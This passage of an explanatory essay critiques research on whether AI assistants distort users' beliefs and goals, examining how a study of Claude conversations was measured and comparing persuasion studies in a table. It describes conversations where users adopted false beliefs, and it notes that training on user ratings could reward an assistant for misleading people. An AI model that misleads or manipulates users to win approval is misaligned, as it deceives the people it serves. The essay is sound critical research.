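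Claude models also did the classification. A small model first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, leaving 110,233, and a larger one rated these on four levels from "none" to "severe". To check the larger model, a human labeler rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

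The main difficulty is that severe cases are rare. A rate of 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If the larger model wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 conversations as severe, that would produce about 1,100 false severe ratings, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error of that size. The small model also introduced an error in the other direction by discarding about 12% of the conversations in which the larger one would have found moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion.

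The check was even weaker for signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs or acted against their values. The researchers adjusted the model's instructions until it agreed with them on a handful of examples. They warn against treating any of the rates as precise.

The study also has no comparison group. Users often already held the distorted belief and asked Claude to confirm it, so some might have ended up believing the same thing without Claude. The study did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so it might not distinguish someone who recovered from a false belief the next morning from someone who held it for years.

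Among the conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower than average where users seemed to have acted against their values. Users apparently noticed when a message didn't sound like them, but not when they had been misled. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings could reward it for misleading people.

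### Whether anyone's goals changed

The outcomes can be sorted like this:

| Study | What the researchers observed | Kind of outcome | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement with political statements | Attitude | One conversation |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, first three experiments | Agreement with policies | Attitude | About 14 minutes of conversation |
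| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, fourth experiment | Share of a £1 bonus donated | Single choice | About 10 minutes of conversation |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Opinions about social media | Attitude | One writing task |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Feelings about political opponents, and emotions | Attitude | Ten days of an altered feed |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Signs of false beliefs and of regretted actions | Factual belief and single choice | One conversation, with no comparison group |

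None of these studies measured lasting changes in people's goals. The closest was the follow-up after five to ten months, which measured agreement with a policy, but a person can change her mind about a policy because she has learned something about its effects, without changing her goals.

These experiments don't rule out the possibility that AI systems can change people's goals. The exposures were short, whereas the father had his daughter's whole childhood. People may talk to the same assistant every day for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain the effects or add to them. *Who's in Charge?* mentions two longer trials of sustained AI use, published in 2025 by Hannah Rose Kirk and Lennart Luettgau and their colleagues. They looked at psychological health and well-being, and neither found a clear long-term benefit.

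To test whether an AI system changes people's goals, researchers would have to track what people pursue over months and in different situations, and distinguish changes in what they want from changes in what they believe. They could do this by giving both groups the same accurate information at the end. If the adviser had only misled the student about lawyers' hours, correcting the figure should bring back her interest in law. If she still didn't want to be a lawyer, and students in the comparison group did, that would be evidence that the adviser had changed her goal.
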